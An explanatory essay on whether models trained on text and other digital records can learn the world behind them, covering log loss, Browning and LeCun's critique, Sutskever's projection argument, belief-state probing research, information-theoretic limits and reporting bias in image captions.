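# Can machine learning on digital records reproduce the world behind them? The simulation-gap objection to training on text

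## The objection and the five claims inside it

The simulation-gap objection is the claim that a system trained on digital records learns a poorer stand-in for the world, and that this limits what the system can do in the world. A record is any stored trace of the world that developers use as training data, mostly text but also images, video, logs and instrument readings. People mostly aim the objection at language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because early language models learned almost entirely from text. The popular version retells Plato's allegory of the cave. Fast Company Middle East's *This is AI's core architectural flaw* likens language models to prisoners who have only ever seen shadows on a wall and mistake the shadows for the objects that cast them. Researchers argue about the objection too, and *The debate over understanding in AI's large language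 models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) surveys their "heated debate" over whether such models understand language, and the physical and social situations it encodes, in anything like the way humans do.

### What a language model does

A language model is a neural network, a very large adjustable mathematical function, that assigns probabilities to the next token of a text, given the text so far. A token is a unit of text, such as a common word, a piece of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. The Wolfram Institute's *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?* explains the task with the unfinished sentence "The best thing about AI is its ability to". One way to get the probabilities would be to find every place where those words occur on the web and in digitised books, and count how often each word comes next. Counting doesn't work for most long passages, because they occur only once, so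 a model has to estimate probabilities for passages that were not in its training text.

Training usually measures how bad a prediction was with log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The formula has no term that refers to the world. Suppose the next word was "learn". If the model gave it a probability of 0.5, the loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. At a probability of 0.01 the loss is about 4.61, and at a probability of 1 it is zero. Training repeats this calculation over trillions of tokens, each time shifting the network's internal numbers slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss.

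The network converts input text into probabilities through a stack of layers. Each layer encodes the text as a list of numbers, often thousands long, called a representation. Much of the dispute is about whether these representations carry information about the things a text describes, or only about the text.

### A loss at every step

The strongest version of the objection is that something is lost at each step from the world to the model. This version does not depend on any particular failing of today's chatbots.

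A wooden back door, for example, sticks in wet weather because the wood takes up moisture, swells across the grain by a millimetre or two, and binds against the frame at one corner. The person who lives there perceives only some of this, through the resistance, the scraping noise, and the knack of lifting the handle while pushing. They write down only what a reader might need, perhaps in a note telling a house guest that the door sticks and needs a shove. They leave out what the guest already knows, such as that doors turn on hinges and that a harder shove moves them further. Most notes of this kind are thrown away, and a few end up on a server from which a developer later copies them. A model trained on those copies learns whatever lowers its loss, which may be only that the words "door", "sticks", "damp" and "shove" tend to appear together.

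A later link cannot restore information that an earlier one dropped. If the writer never recorded how hard to push, no processing can recover the force from that note. The losses are also systematic, because people leave out what everybody knows. They may therefore write down the most basic facts about the physical world least often, and if so, more text of the same kind brings little improvement. This is the better argument behind Fast Company Middle East's remark that "more shadows on the wall do not equal reality".

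The chain follows only one note about one door, though. The web also holds joinery manuals, tables of timber shrinkage and physics textbooks, and one writer may record what another leaves out. Instruments record conditions without a human observer, so a humidity log can show moisture that nobody felt. Every step loses some information, but whether the losses add up to a gap that matters is a separate, largely empirical question.

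### From robot simulators to the limits of language

Robotics has an older version of this idea. Engineers often train a robot's control program in a physics simulator, because a simulated robot can fall over ten thousand times without damaging any hardware. The program may then fail on a real robot, because real friction, motor lag and sensor noise differ from the simulated versions, and the program may have come to rely on quirks that only the simulator has. Roboticists call this the reality gap, or the sim-to-real gap. They narrow it by measuring the hardware more carefully, by randomly varying the simulated friction and masses so that the program works across a range of values, or by finishing the training on the real robot.

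The analogy with text is decent but imperfect. In both cases the learner trains on a substitute for what it will eventually encounter. But engineers write a simulator, errors included, whereas the world partly causes its own records, including the note about the door.

In *AI and the limits of language*, an August 2022 essay in the magazine Noema, Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun made the case against text in particular. Browning worked on the philosophy of AI at New York University. LeCun, who had received the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, was chief AI scientist at Meta. They wrote the essay shortly after a Google engineer declared the company's chatbot LaMDA a person.

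Their argument starts from the premise that every way of representing something compresses it, and that different ways keep different information. Language is good at describing discrete objects, their properties and the relations between them, at a high level of abstraction. It is bad at describing irregular shapes, motion and the movements needed to surf a wave. Pictures have trouble expressing alternatives, such as "Either Picasso or Twombly". Similarly, reading a score, hearing a recording and being able to play the piece each involve different information about the music.

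Words also convey little by themselves. A reader of "the box was in the pen" needs knowledge from outside the sentence to decide whether "pen" means an ink pen or a playpen. People can do this because they share a nonlinguistic understanding of the world. A language model has only the surrounding words. Browning and LeCun grant that this gives it some genuine understanding, but of a shallow kind, like that of students who have picked up their professor's jargon. They conclude that language alone cannot bring a system close to human-like intelligence, even if the training went on "until the heat death of the universe".

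Some of their evidence is now out of date. They wrote that these systems had a memory of roughly a paragraph and could explain long division but not do it. Neither is true of the leading models of 2026. The argument about compression does not depend on those examples, but its conclusion is much stronger than its premises support. If language compresses, it leaves something out, but a learner with an enormous amount of language might still be able to work out what is missing, or might not need all of it.

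### LeCun's bet and Sutskever's remark

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded a company on this view, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI). It has raised $1.03 billion, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. AMI Labs' *Real World. Real Intelligence* states the company's creed that real intelligence "does not start in language. It starts in the world". AMI is developing world models, which are internal structures that track the states of some domain and how they change, and that a system uses to predict or act. Camera and sensor data are full of unpredictable detail, such as the exact flutter of leaves in the wind. AMI's networks therefore turn an observation into an abstract representation that drops such detail, and predict the next representation instead of the next image. Some also take a proposed action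 as input, so that a system can compare the likely results of several actions before choosing one. LeCun said in a talk at Brown University that this approach would take images, video, audio and scientific data instead of large amounts of text (Brown University, 2026).

He has not softened his position on text. Gamble's *AI for the Real World* quotes him as saying "We're never going to get to human-level AI by just training on text," after he calculated how a model's reading compares with what a small child sees. The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026) reports that, at a meeting in Seoul in October 2026, he acknowledged that next-word prediction excels at coding and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but said that most information in the real world is much less predictable.

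The following month an Anthropic mathematician, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Elon Musk announced that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied that there was still no level-5 autonomous driving, meaning a car that can drive itself anywhere without a human ready to take over, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours. He added that no robot could come close to what an eight-year-old does with no prior training (NDTV, *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*, 2026). Other users answered that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and that driverless cars already carry paying customers.

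The driving example has a further difficulty. LeCun added that the industry has billions of hours of training data for the task. He meant this as a sign of how poorly present methods learn, which is fair, but those hours are presumably recordings from cars rather than text. If driving remains unsolved despite them, a lack of sensory records cannot be the whole explanation.

AMI's alternative also learns from records, since video and sensor logs are stored traces of the world just as text is. Fei-Fei Li, who founded the world-model company World Labs, writes in an essay quoted in Fortune (2026) that language models learn "the statistical structure of text" and world models "the statistical structure of space and time". On that description, both learn statistics from data. LeCun objects to relying on text and to predicting every detail of the data. Anyone who applied the simulation-gap objection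 to all digital records would have to apply it to AMI as well. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus comes close to doing so in *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun*. He shares the doubts about language models but expects AMI to produce another opaque network. He thinks a world model has to hold explicit, retrievable knowledge about time, space, causality and objects.

Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, rejects the contrast between language models and world models. Formally, a world model needs a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change states, and a starting point. A language model fits this definition, with the text so far as the state, the choice of the next token as the action, and appending that token as the rule. This is true but shows little, since a state consisting of text is not the state of a kitchen, and Dubois grants that the rule is trivial. His distinction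 between interface and representation is more useful. Tokens are the network's input and output, but it could be tracking something quite different in between. He also gives a practical reason why text came first. The internet supplies on the order of 10¹³ tokens, against perhaps 10⁹ samples that record an observation, an action and what followed.

The best-known reply to the objection is older than AMI. On 15 March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever spoke with Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia. In the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he concedes that a network trained to predict the next word may look as if it learns only statistical correlations. But he argues that to compress those correlations really well, it has to learn some representation of the process that produced the text, and that the text "is actually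 a projection of the world". He adds that the network learns this process with higher fidelity as its predictions become more accurate.

A projection is a shadow, so Sutskever and the critics are using the same picture, but they disagree about how much a learner can recover from it. One shadow of a cup may not reveal whether the cup has a handle, but a CT scanner can reconstruct the inside of a body from X-ray shadows taken at many angles. Sutskever's intuition was that text is rich enough for the second kind of recovery, but he offered no proof. The Decoder reports that LeCun has since said Sutskever "apparently" no longer believes in scaling up text models as the route to general AI. Even if LeCun is right, Sutskever could still think that text is a projection of the world.

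### Five claims

Browning and LeCun's essay runs together at least five complaints, and they need different evidence.

The omission claim is that records leave out much of the world, so no learner can recover the missing parts from them. The surfer's movements and the force needed to open the swollen door are examples. The claim fails to the extent that a model trained only on records recovers the kinds of facts they supposedly leave out.

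The ambiguity claim is that many different worlds could have produced the same records, so the records don't determine which one is ours. The box in the pen is a small example. A proof that only one structure fits records like ours, apart from differences in labelling, would refute the claim.

The shortcut claim is that even where the records determine the structure behind them, training finds rules that merely predict well, as when students repeat jargon without understanding it. Researchers can test this by looking inside trained models. The claim is wrong if they find the right structure there and show that the model's predictions depend on it, including in unfamiliar cases where a rule of thumb would give a different answer.

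The reference claim is more philosophical. It is that even if a model has the right structure, its symbols are not about anything outside the text. Browning and LeCun write that a language model's knowledge "begins and ends with more words", and others have argued for the claim with thought experiments about an eavesdropping octopus and a learner who has only a dictionary. No measurement alone would settle this. Refuting the claim requires explaining what makes anyone's words about things, and then showing that a text-trained model meets those conditions.

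The last claim, the passivity claim, is that reading records cannot teach what acting teaches, especially what would happen if someone intervened. To intervene is to set the value of something from outside, as an experimenter does, rather than just observe the value it happens to take. A model trained only on records would be a counterexample if it correctly predicted the results of interventions that those records do not describe.

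One of these claims can be false of a model while another is true. A complete list of the moves in a chess game fixes where every piece stands, so nothing about the position is missing or ambiguous, but a network might still predict the next move from habits of play without tracking the board. Even if it does track the board, a defender of the reference claim can say that its symbol for a bishop doesn't refer to any bishop. A model trained on a full record of barometer readings and weather might forecast storms very well but be unable to predict whether pushing the needle down by hand would bring rain. Conversely, a person blind from birth misses a great deal about red but can still talk about it.

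Omission and ambiguity are the closest pair, because when the records leave out a fact, several possible worlds will often fit them. But a fact can be omitted without being ambiguous. Hardly anyone writes that a dropped cup fell downwards, yet all the mentions of broken cups and swept floors are enough to establish that it did.

### Three senses of "reproduce"

To "reproduce" the world can mean three things. A tide table reproduces the tide at a harbour by predicting the water level, though it may contain nothing about the moon. A physical model of the moon, the sun and the sea bed reproduces the tide in a second sense, because it contains the structure that makes the water rise. In the third sense, a reproduction must be an actual tide, which only the sea can provide.

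The philosopher John Searle used weather to distinguish the third sense. He observed in 1980 that nobody supposes a computer simulation of a rainstorm will leave us drenched. He was arguing against the idea that running the right program is enough for understanding, and he thought that people who held it had confused simulating a thing with duplicating it. He is plainly right about rain. Other cases are less clear, since a simulated addition does seem to be an addition, and whether understanding is more like rain or more like addition is a question about minds. The simulation-gap objection concerns what a system can learn and do, and a simulated storm that leaves everyone dry can still help forecasters decide when a town should evacuate.

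We can therefore set aside the third sense, but the difference between the first two matters a great deal. The shortcut claim is in effect that training produces prediction without structure. The reference claim requires only a connection between a symbol and a thing, such as the word "rain" has to rain without being wet. It doesn't require the third sense, though it may seem to.

### What goes into a model in 2026

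The performance of the best models is not a clean test of these claims, because none of them learned from text alone. Even in 2023, Sutskever described two stages of training. The model first learns to predict text, and then people working with AI systems teach it how to behave. In a common version of the second stage, people score sample answers, another network learns to predict the scores, and developers adjust the model so that it earns higher scores. GPT-4 could also read images, as NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) noted. In December 2025, in the podcast episode *EP20* (2025), LeCun dismissed the industry's recipe, which he said included synthetic data, thousands of people hired to teach the systems, and ever more variants of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward.

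The leading models of 2026 learn from text, images, human and AI feedback, and from practice in software environments. There, a model writes and runs code or operates other programs, and it receives a reward when the result passes a check. Sutskever said in 2023 that the second stage of training taught the network no new knowledge, only what its makers wanted it to be. That claim is hard to defend for a model that has learned from the results of many thousands of attempts.

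A success by such a model therefore cannot show that text is enough. If it correctly works out how a stack of plates will topple, the knowledge may have come from a physics textbook, from photographs or from a later stage of training. The Riemann proof is even less help, because a proof consists of symbols, and the written record of mathematics leaves out very little of the subject. LeCun can accept the proof without changing his position. Failures are almost as hard to interpret, since a robot that drops a cup may have poor motors, slow software or too little practice. To find out what text contributes, researchers have to isolate it, either by training a network on text alone and testing it on something else, or by building a small artificial world in which they know exactly what the records contain.

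## Why predicting text rewards a model of what produced it

The argument behind Sutskever's remark about projections starts from the premise that people write what they do because of what they saw, believed and wanted. Anyone who knows these causes can predict the text better. Training rewards better prediction, so it rewards a network for modelling the causes of text, including whatever parts of the world influenced it. If the argument works, it counts against the shortcut claim, because a network that modelled the real structure would predict better than one that relied on rules of thumb. It also weakens the omission claim, because a network could infer a fact that nobody wrote down from its effects on what people did write.

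The nearest cause of a text is usually its writer. A dragon in a novel comes from the novelist's imagination, and a wrong train time in an email comes from someone's mistaken belief. A model of the causes of text is therefore largely a model of writers, and it captures the world only to the extent that the world affected what they wrote.

It is also fairly clear that knowing the causes of a text helps predict it. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) treats each document as having a hidden context that changes the odds of the next word. If the context is friends in a bar, "beer" and "wine" become more likely, even if "bar" has not appeared. The claim that training rewards this knowledge needs more care, and depends on what log loss measures.

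### The two parts of the loss

Let P be the true probabilities of the possible next tokens after some passage, and let Q be the probabilities that the model assigns. Averaged over the tokens that might come next, the loss splits into two parts:

expected log loss = H(P) + KL(P ‖ Q)

H(P) is the entropy of the source, −Σ P(x) ln P(x), summed over every possible next token x. Even a predictor that knows the true probabilities exactly has this much loss on average, so training cannot reduce the loss below H(P). For a fair coin, H(P) is about 0.69.

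KL(P ‖ Q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)), which measures how far the model's probabilities, Q, are from the true ones, P. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. Suppose a bent coin lands heads 90% of the time and a model gives heads a probability of 0.5. The entropy is 0.325, the divergence is 0.368, and the model's expected loss is their sum, 0.693.

Training can lower only the divergence, so a network whose expected loss keeps falling is getting closer to the true probabilities. These are probabilities of text, though, and the formula guarantees nothing about the world unless matching the text requires keeping track of the world. Nobody knows the entropy of real text, so a developer who sees the loss level off can't tell from the loss alone how much further a better model could lower it.

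### A log of umbrellas

An invented example shows how matching a record can require tracking something outside it. Each day, someone records only whether the people passing a window carried umbrellas. The weather is either wet or dry, and has a 0.9 probability of staying the same from one day to the next. Umbrellas appear on 90% of wet days and 20% of dry ones. In the long run half the days are wet, so umbrellas appear on 55% of days.

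Suppose a predictor starts with even odds of rain and reads the entry "umbrella". The probability of rain with an umbrella was 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the probability of dry weather with an umbrella was 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, so the probability that it is raining is now 0.45/0.55, or 0.82. Because the weather may change overnight, the probability of rain tomorrow is about 0.75. The probability of an umbrella tomorrow is then about 0.73, well above the base rate of 0.55.

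The predictor could get that far using only the rule that umbrella days tend to follow one another, but that rule fails on longer logs. After two umbrella days in a row, the probability of another is 0.79. After a day without umbrellas and then a day with them, it is only 0.56, although both logs end with the same entry. The best forecast depends on the whole log, but only through the current probability of rain. If that probability is b, the best forecast of an umbrella tomorrow is 0.27 + 0.56b, so either number can be calculated from the other. A network that always gave the best forecast would therefore carry a running estimate of the weather, though no entry mentions weather. Nothing would label the estimate as rain, and some other two-state cause could have produced the same log.

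Training rewards tracking the weather, but a predictor can get roughly three quarters of the possible improvement by using only the latest entry. A predictor that always predicts 0.55 has an average loss of 0.69. Using only the latest entry reduces this to 0.61, and tracking the weather properly reduces it to about 0.58, which is the entropy of the log.

### Belief states inside networks

A predictor's belief state is the set of probabilities it should assign to the hidden states of a process, given everything it has seen so far. In the umbrella example, the belief state is b. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether networks develop belief states when trained only to predict the next token. They started from another of Sutskever's remarks, that predicting the next token well "means that you understand the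 underlying reality" behind it. They found this intuition natural but too informal to test.

They generated sequences from hidden Markov models, which are processes that move at random among hidden states and emit a symbol with each move, much as the weather produces umbrellas. An ideal observer of such a process updates its beliefs by the rule

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where η is the current list of probabilities for the hidden states and x is the symbol just seen. Each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability of emitting x while moving from one particular state to another, and the denominator rescales the new list so that it adds up to 1. The umbrella calculation applied this rule to two states.

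One of their processes, called Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. A belief about three states is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty, and repeated updating scatters the points in a fractal pattern. The researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences from Mess3. They then used linear regression to look for a plane in its 64-number representations where each input landed on the right belief. They found the fractal, and it grew sharper during training. To check that regression had not imposed the pattern, they shuffled which belief went with which input, and all the points collapsed to the middle of the triangle.

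Another process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but a network must remember it to predict the third. The distances between the network's representations closely matched the distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but poorly matched those between next-symbol probabilities (R² = 0.31). Training on the next token therefore rewards keeping any information that will matter to a later one, which answers the common complaint that a next-token predictor only looks one word ahead.

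These worlds were tiny, with three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. The experiment showed that the beliefs could be read off the network, but not that the network used them. The tidy layout was a result of training and not a requirement of the task, since someone had built a transformer by hand that solved the three-bit task without it. In a follow-up, *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues traced how a transformer builds the layout. Attention, which brings information forward from earlier tokens, moves information around within the space of beliefs.

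*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) tested six ordinary open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, rather than toy networks, without further training. The researchers gave each model a sequence of 20,000 letters generated by one of 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed, so the language model had to infer both the kind of process and its current state. Predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters, then levelled off. The researchers then trained probes, small models that extract a chosen fact from a network's representations, to recover the belief state. At the best layer, the fit ranged from 0.83 to 0.99.

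The researchers also replaced the representation of one belief with that of another over the last ten letters, and the model's predictions shifted to those that the inserted belief implied. Inserting an arbitrary belief didn't have this effect. This is good evidence that the models use the information, though the researchers could not determine whether the part of a belief that leaves the next letter unchanged affects later predictions.

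The models still fell short of optimal prediction. Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted about as well as a rule that uses only the last three to five letters, though on one process it matched a rule using eleven. The researchers had also selected processes that the models could predict well. But nobody had trained the models on such processes. Ordinary training had given them a general ability to infer a hidden cause from a sequence of symbols, which the argument from prediction requires.

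### When predicting is harder than writing

The weather in the umbrella example has only two states, while b can take infinitely many values. Shai and colleagues point out that predicting data often requires a much more complex mechanism than the one that produced them. The mechanism that produces the data is in some state, and the predictor has to infer which.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, made a similar point about human authors in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He argued that a model trained on human text isn't limited to the intelligence of the people who wrote it. For example, a web page might list products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. The author picked the primes and multiplied them, which is easy, but a predictor sees the product first and has to factor it, which is extremely hard when the numbers are large. Similarly,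 a predictor has to anticipate the results that a scientist only has to report. People also make mistakes without effort, but predicting a particular person's mistakes takes detailed knowledge of that person. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who can play an error-prone character without being error-prone herself.

*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) retells an example it credits to Yudkowsky and Soares. Doctors facing a new disease can record that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later developed a fever without understanding the disease. But a system that predicted such notes more and more accurately would eventually need something like a theory of the disease. This is a better reply to the omission claim than any example about prime numbers, because the notes could contain enough evidence to work out the theory even though no note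 states it and no doctor knows it.

The prime number example, however, shows a weakness in the argument, because training can reward an ability that no network ever acquires. The product of two primes determines its factors, apart from their order. If the text always lists the smaller factor first, the entropy is zero and all the loss on those tokens is divergence. The reward for learning to factor is then as large as it could be, yet Yudkowsky says that GPT obviously won't manage it for large primes.

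Yudkowsky also called it a "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being an actual human. Several commenters rejected this, arguing that two tasks can only be compared at a fixed level of performance. No one can predict the internet almost perfectly, but it is possible to predict it well enough to function like a typical person. Human life also includes tasks with no ceiling on performance, such as chess. A narrower claim still holds, that log loss keeps rewarding improvement after a model passes human ability.

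His last line denies that GPTs are "Simulators", a term from the title of a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus. A language model writes by drawing a token from its own probabilities, adding it to the text, and predicting again. In the essay, janus compares a model run this way to a law of physics, and the characters and situations in its text, called simulacra, to the things that obey the law. A student's wrong exam answer isn't an error in the laws of physics, and a model that writes a foolish answer may likewise be continuing the text as a foolish person would, since log loss rewards realism and not truth. A wrong answer to one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the right structure.

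The essay concedes to the critics that a few pages of text leave most of the situation that produced them undetermined, and that different "laws" might fit the training data equally well but make different predictions about anything new. A reply under *GPTs are predictors not imitators* addresses the dispute over names by suggesting that people use "GPT" for two things, only one of which deserves to be called a simulator. The natural division is between the network, which outputs probabilities, and the repeated sampling that turns them into a story. If so, Yudkowsky and janus hardly disagree about what training rewards.

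### Between the reward and the result

Someone on LessWrong, the forum where both essays appeared, asked why anyone thinks predicting text requires understanding the world. Suppose you are learning to count sheep by adding up herds, but you see only a long list of sums. After a million examples you can complete "5 + 4 =" very reliably, but have you learned anything about sheep?

A model trained only on a record of sums would not learn about sheep from it, because the sums are the same for sheep as for coins and knowing about sheep would not improve any prediction. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) states the general principle that features of the past that never change the next-token probabilities are irrelevant to the loss. A farmer's diary is different, because what sheep do affects what the farmer writes next. The argument from prediction therefore covers only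 the parts of the world that affect the text, and how much that includes depends on the records.

One person replied by asking the questioner to name an aspect of the world that a language model fails to understand, then observed that any answer would be text, which a perfect predictor could have produced. This doesn't establish much, because a model can write "I have never touched wool" without having touched wool, and no actual model is a perfect predictor. Another person made the more sober and more damaging objection that a network won't learn a deep understanding of anything where a shallow one works.

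How much training rewards a deeper model depends on how often a shallow one works. In the umbrella log, remembering one day was nearly enough. The reward also depends on how often the deeper knowledge helps, because training averages the loss over all the text. Knowing a fact that lowered the loss by 1 on one token in a billion would lower the average by a billionth, and slightly better comma placement could easily lower it more. The argument describes the best possible predictor, but real training uses a network of limited size and a limited amount of text, and stops well short of that. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* concludes that language models more likely learn "bags of heuristics" than a model of the world.

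Scott Alexander replies to a cruder version of this view in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026). He points out that evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, but someone doing a sum isn't thinking about either. He adds that, according to the theory of predictive coding, brains learn largely by predicting their next sensory input. He also cites research at Anthropic on how Claude predicts where a line of text will end. The researchers found that Claude represents quantities such as the current character count as positions on a helix in six dimensions, and compares them by rotation. Alexander is right that "it only predicts the next token" describes the training task and tells us very little about the mechanism. For the same reason, the task alone doesn't show whether the mechanism is shallow or a model of the world.

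The mechanism also depends on inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer some explanations over others that fit the data equally well. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five independent hidden processes and combined their outputs into a single token from a vocabulary of 432. The data did not indicate that there were five processes. A network could track every combination of their states, which would take 242 dimensions, or track each process separately, which would take 10. The trained transformers tracked them separately, using about 11 dimensions even when they had ample room to track every combination.

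The researchers then replaced a fraction of the tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell whether a given token is genuine, so beliefs about the five processes become linked, and tracking the processes separately gives worse predictions. The networks still tracked them separately, settling on about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. When heavy noise made this simplification much less accurate, the networks later expanded into more dimensions and recovered some of the lost accuracy. When the noise was light, the simplification lost little accuracy, and the networks kept it to the end of training.

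## What records leave out, and whether they fit only one world

The omission claim has a theorem behind it, the data processing inequality. Let W be the state of the world, T the text that people wrote about it, and M the model that training produces from the text. The mutual information I(W; T) measures how much a reader can learn about the world from the text. It is the entropy of W before reading minus the entropy that remains afterwards, so it is zero when the text has nothing to do with the world. If the world affects the model only through the text, then

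I(W; M) ≤ I(W; T)

In words, the model cannot contain more information about the world than the text does. A bigger network or longer training doesn't change this.

The inequality applies only to information about the world. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) explains that a communication channel can create new information, because one message can turn into several different ones, but it cannot create information about an earlier message. A language model can describe a street that nobody has described before, but the description will contain no information about a real street. Information is lost when different causes lead to the same record, as when the note about the sticking door reads the same however much force the door needs.

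*Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) adds the condition that there are no other sources of information. The leading models of 2026 have several, including images and the results of running code, so text alone does not determine how much they can learn. The condition nearly holds for a model trained only on text, but engineers who know something about the world still choose the network's design.

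### How high the ceiling is

The inequality doesn't specify how high the ceiling is, and many poor records together can make it high. Suppose a bridge is equally likely to be open or closed, and each person who writes about it is right 60% of the time. One report provides about 0.03 of the one bit needed to settle the question. But the majority of 101 independent reports is wrong only about 2% of the time, so together they provide at least 0.85 bits. If the other 100 writers had copied the first, the total would still be 0.03 bits.

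The omission claim therefore requires both that each record leaves out a lot and that different records leave out the same things. That would happen if, for example, nobody who writes about a sticking door ever mentions the force involved.

High mutual information between the records and the world doesn't guarantee a knowledgeable model either, because it doesn't measure how much computation is needed to extract the information. For example, the product of two large primes contains complete information about its factors, but in practice a model can't find them.

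The same inequality applies when developers train a model on text that another model wrote. If the first model learned about the world only from T, its output contains at most as much information about the world as T does, and usually less. Such text can still be useful. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure of what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, and by that measure computation can create information. Writing out every step of a proof adds nothing that the axioms didn't already imply, but it makes the result much easier to learn. The limit also no longer holds if an outside source of information is used to check the text. For example, a developer who keeps only the programs that pass their tests adds information from the tests, which the first model may not have had.

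### LeCun's arithmetic

LeCun's case against training on text alone rests partly on a calculation, which he repeated in an interview in November 2026. *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives his figures. A language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, almost all the public text on the internet, and each token takes about 3 bytes to store. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, during which the optic nerves carried about 2 megabytes a second. He says both totals are close to 100 terabytes.

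The multiplication is right, giving between 60 and 90 terabytes for the text and 115 for the child's vision. The inputs are reasonable too. Sixteen thousand hours is 11 hours a day, and the 2 megabytes come from assuming about a million nerve fibres per eye, each carrying a byte a second, as Gamble reports. LeCun told Gamble that reading all the text would take a person about 400,000 years, which is roughly right for someone reading eight hours a day.

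His conclusion that human-level AI will never come from text alone doesn't follow from these numbers. The totals are nearly equal, so if experience were measured in bytes, a language model would already have had about as much as a four-year-old.

Bytes are also a poor measure of information about the world. By LeCun's figures, the eye sends 7.2 gigabytes in an hour of looking at a ceiling. If a token is roughly a word, as he assumes, that is as much data as about 24,000 novels. Much of this data nearly repeats what the eye sent a moment earlier, and much of the rest is detail that LeCun wants his networks to discard.

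Text can also be compressed, though less than visual data. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that English might carry as little as 0.6 bits a character. At about four characters a token, LeCun's 60 to 90 terabytes of text would shrink to between 6 and 9. Redundancy in vision can still be useful, because a child can learn how objects move from the small differences between one moment and the next.

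People blind from birth receive none of the 115 terabytes of visual data in the calculation and still reach human-level intelligence, so the quantity of visual data can't be what matters. This doesn't show that text is enough, because they still have touch, hearing and movement.

The comparison also leaves out how many different observers contribute to text. A four-year-old has mostly seen one home and a few streets, while the written record includes reports from billions of people, and from telescopes, microscopes and seismographs, about things no child could see.

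A good reply is that people wrote all that text, like the note about the sticking door, for readers who already share their physical world. The text might therefore contain a great deal that adults don't know but very little of what every four-year-old already knows. LeCun's argument is much stronger when it concerns the kind of information rather than the amount, and researchers can check this version by comparing what people write with what they see.

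### What people don't bother to write

In 2013 the computational linguists Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme called this problem reporting bias, a mismatch between how often people write about something and how often it happens. Breathing is the usual example. People write to communicate, and, as *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) explains, breathing is too obvious to be worth communicating. The phrase "people murder" is more likely in text than "people breathe", so earlier models trained on text rated murder as more likely than breathing.

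But text with misleading frequencies may still contain the information needed to correct them. "Green banana" is a more common phrase than "yellow banana", presumably because a green one is worth remarking on. A learner that treats frequency in text as frequency in the world will conclude that most bananas are green, while one that has some idea of why people mention things could conclude from the same phrases that most are not. Similarly, a report that a man stopped breathing is news only if people normally breathe.

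The murder and banana examples come from *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, in which Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) looked for reporting bias in the captions used to teach models to connect images with words. They started from the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers give as much information as the occasion needs and no more. Someone who posts a photograph will write "a cat and a dog", not "a cat to the left of a dog". The researchers predicted that people writing captions would rarely mention where things are, how many there are, what is absent, or what happened before or after.

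Researchers searched LAION, a collection of about two billion captioned images from the web, and checked samples by hand. They estimated that only 0.1% of captions actually described a spatial relation, 0.1% a negation, 0.2% a relation in time and 1.7% a count. By comparison, 3.2% contain the word "black".

Versions of OpenCLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, did badly at the same things when trained on LAION. Asked whether one object was on, under, to the left of or to the right of another, they chose correctly 26% to 31% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. When they had to pick the one true caption of the form "a photo of a dog that is not brown" from four, most scored about 12%, worse than guessing, because they tended to ignore the "not". They did better at counting, which appears more often in the captions.

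More data of the same kind hardly helped. Kamath and colleagues compared 32 OpenCLIP models trained on collections of 80 million to 2 billion images. Larger models and more training did not improve the spatial or temporal scores, and improved negation only slightly. Counting improved, but so slowly that reaching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more computation. Adding captions translated from other languages didn't help overall.

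An experiment supports reporting bias as the cause. People captioned the same 100 photographs under different instructions. Under the instructions from an existing dataset, only 2 of the 100 captions contained a negation and 2 a relation in time. When the instructions explicitly asked for these, the numbers rose to 52 and 44. The writers could evidently see and describe the missing facts, but normally had no reason to mention them.

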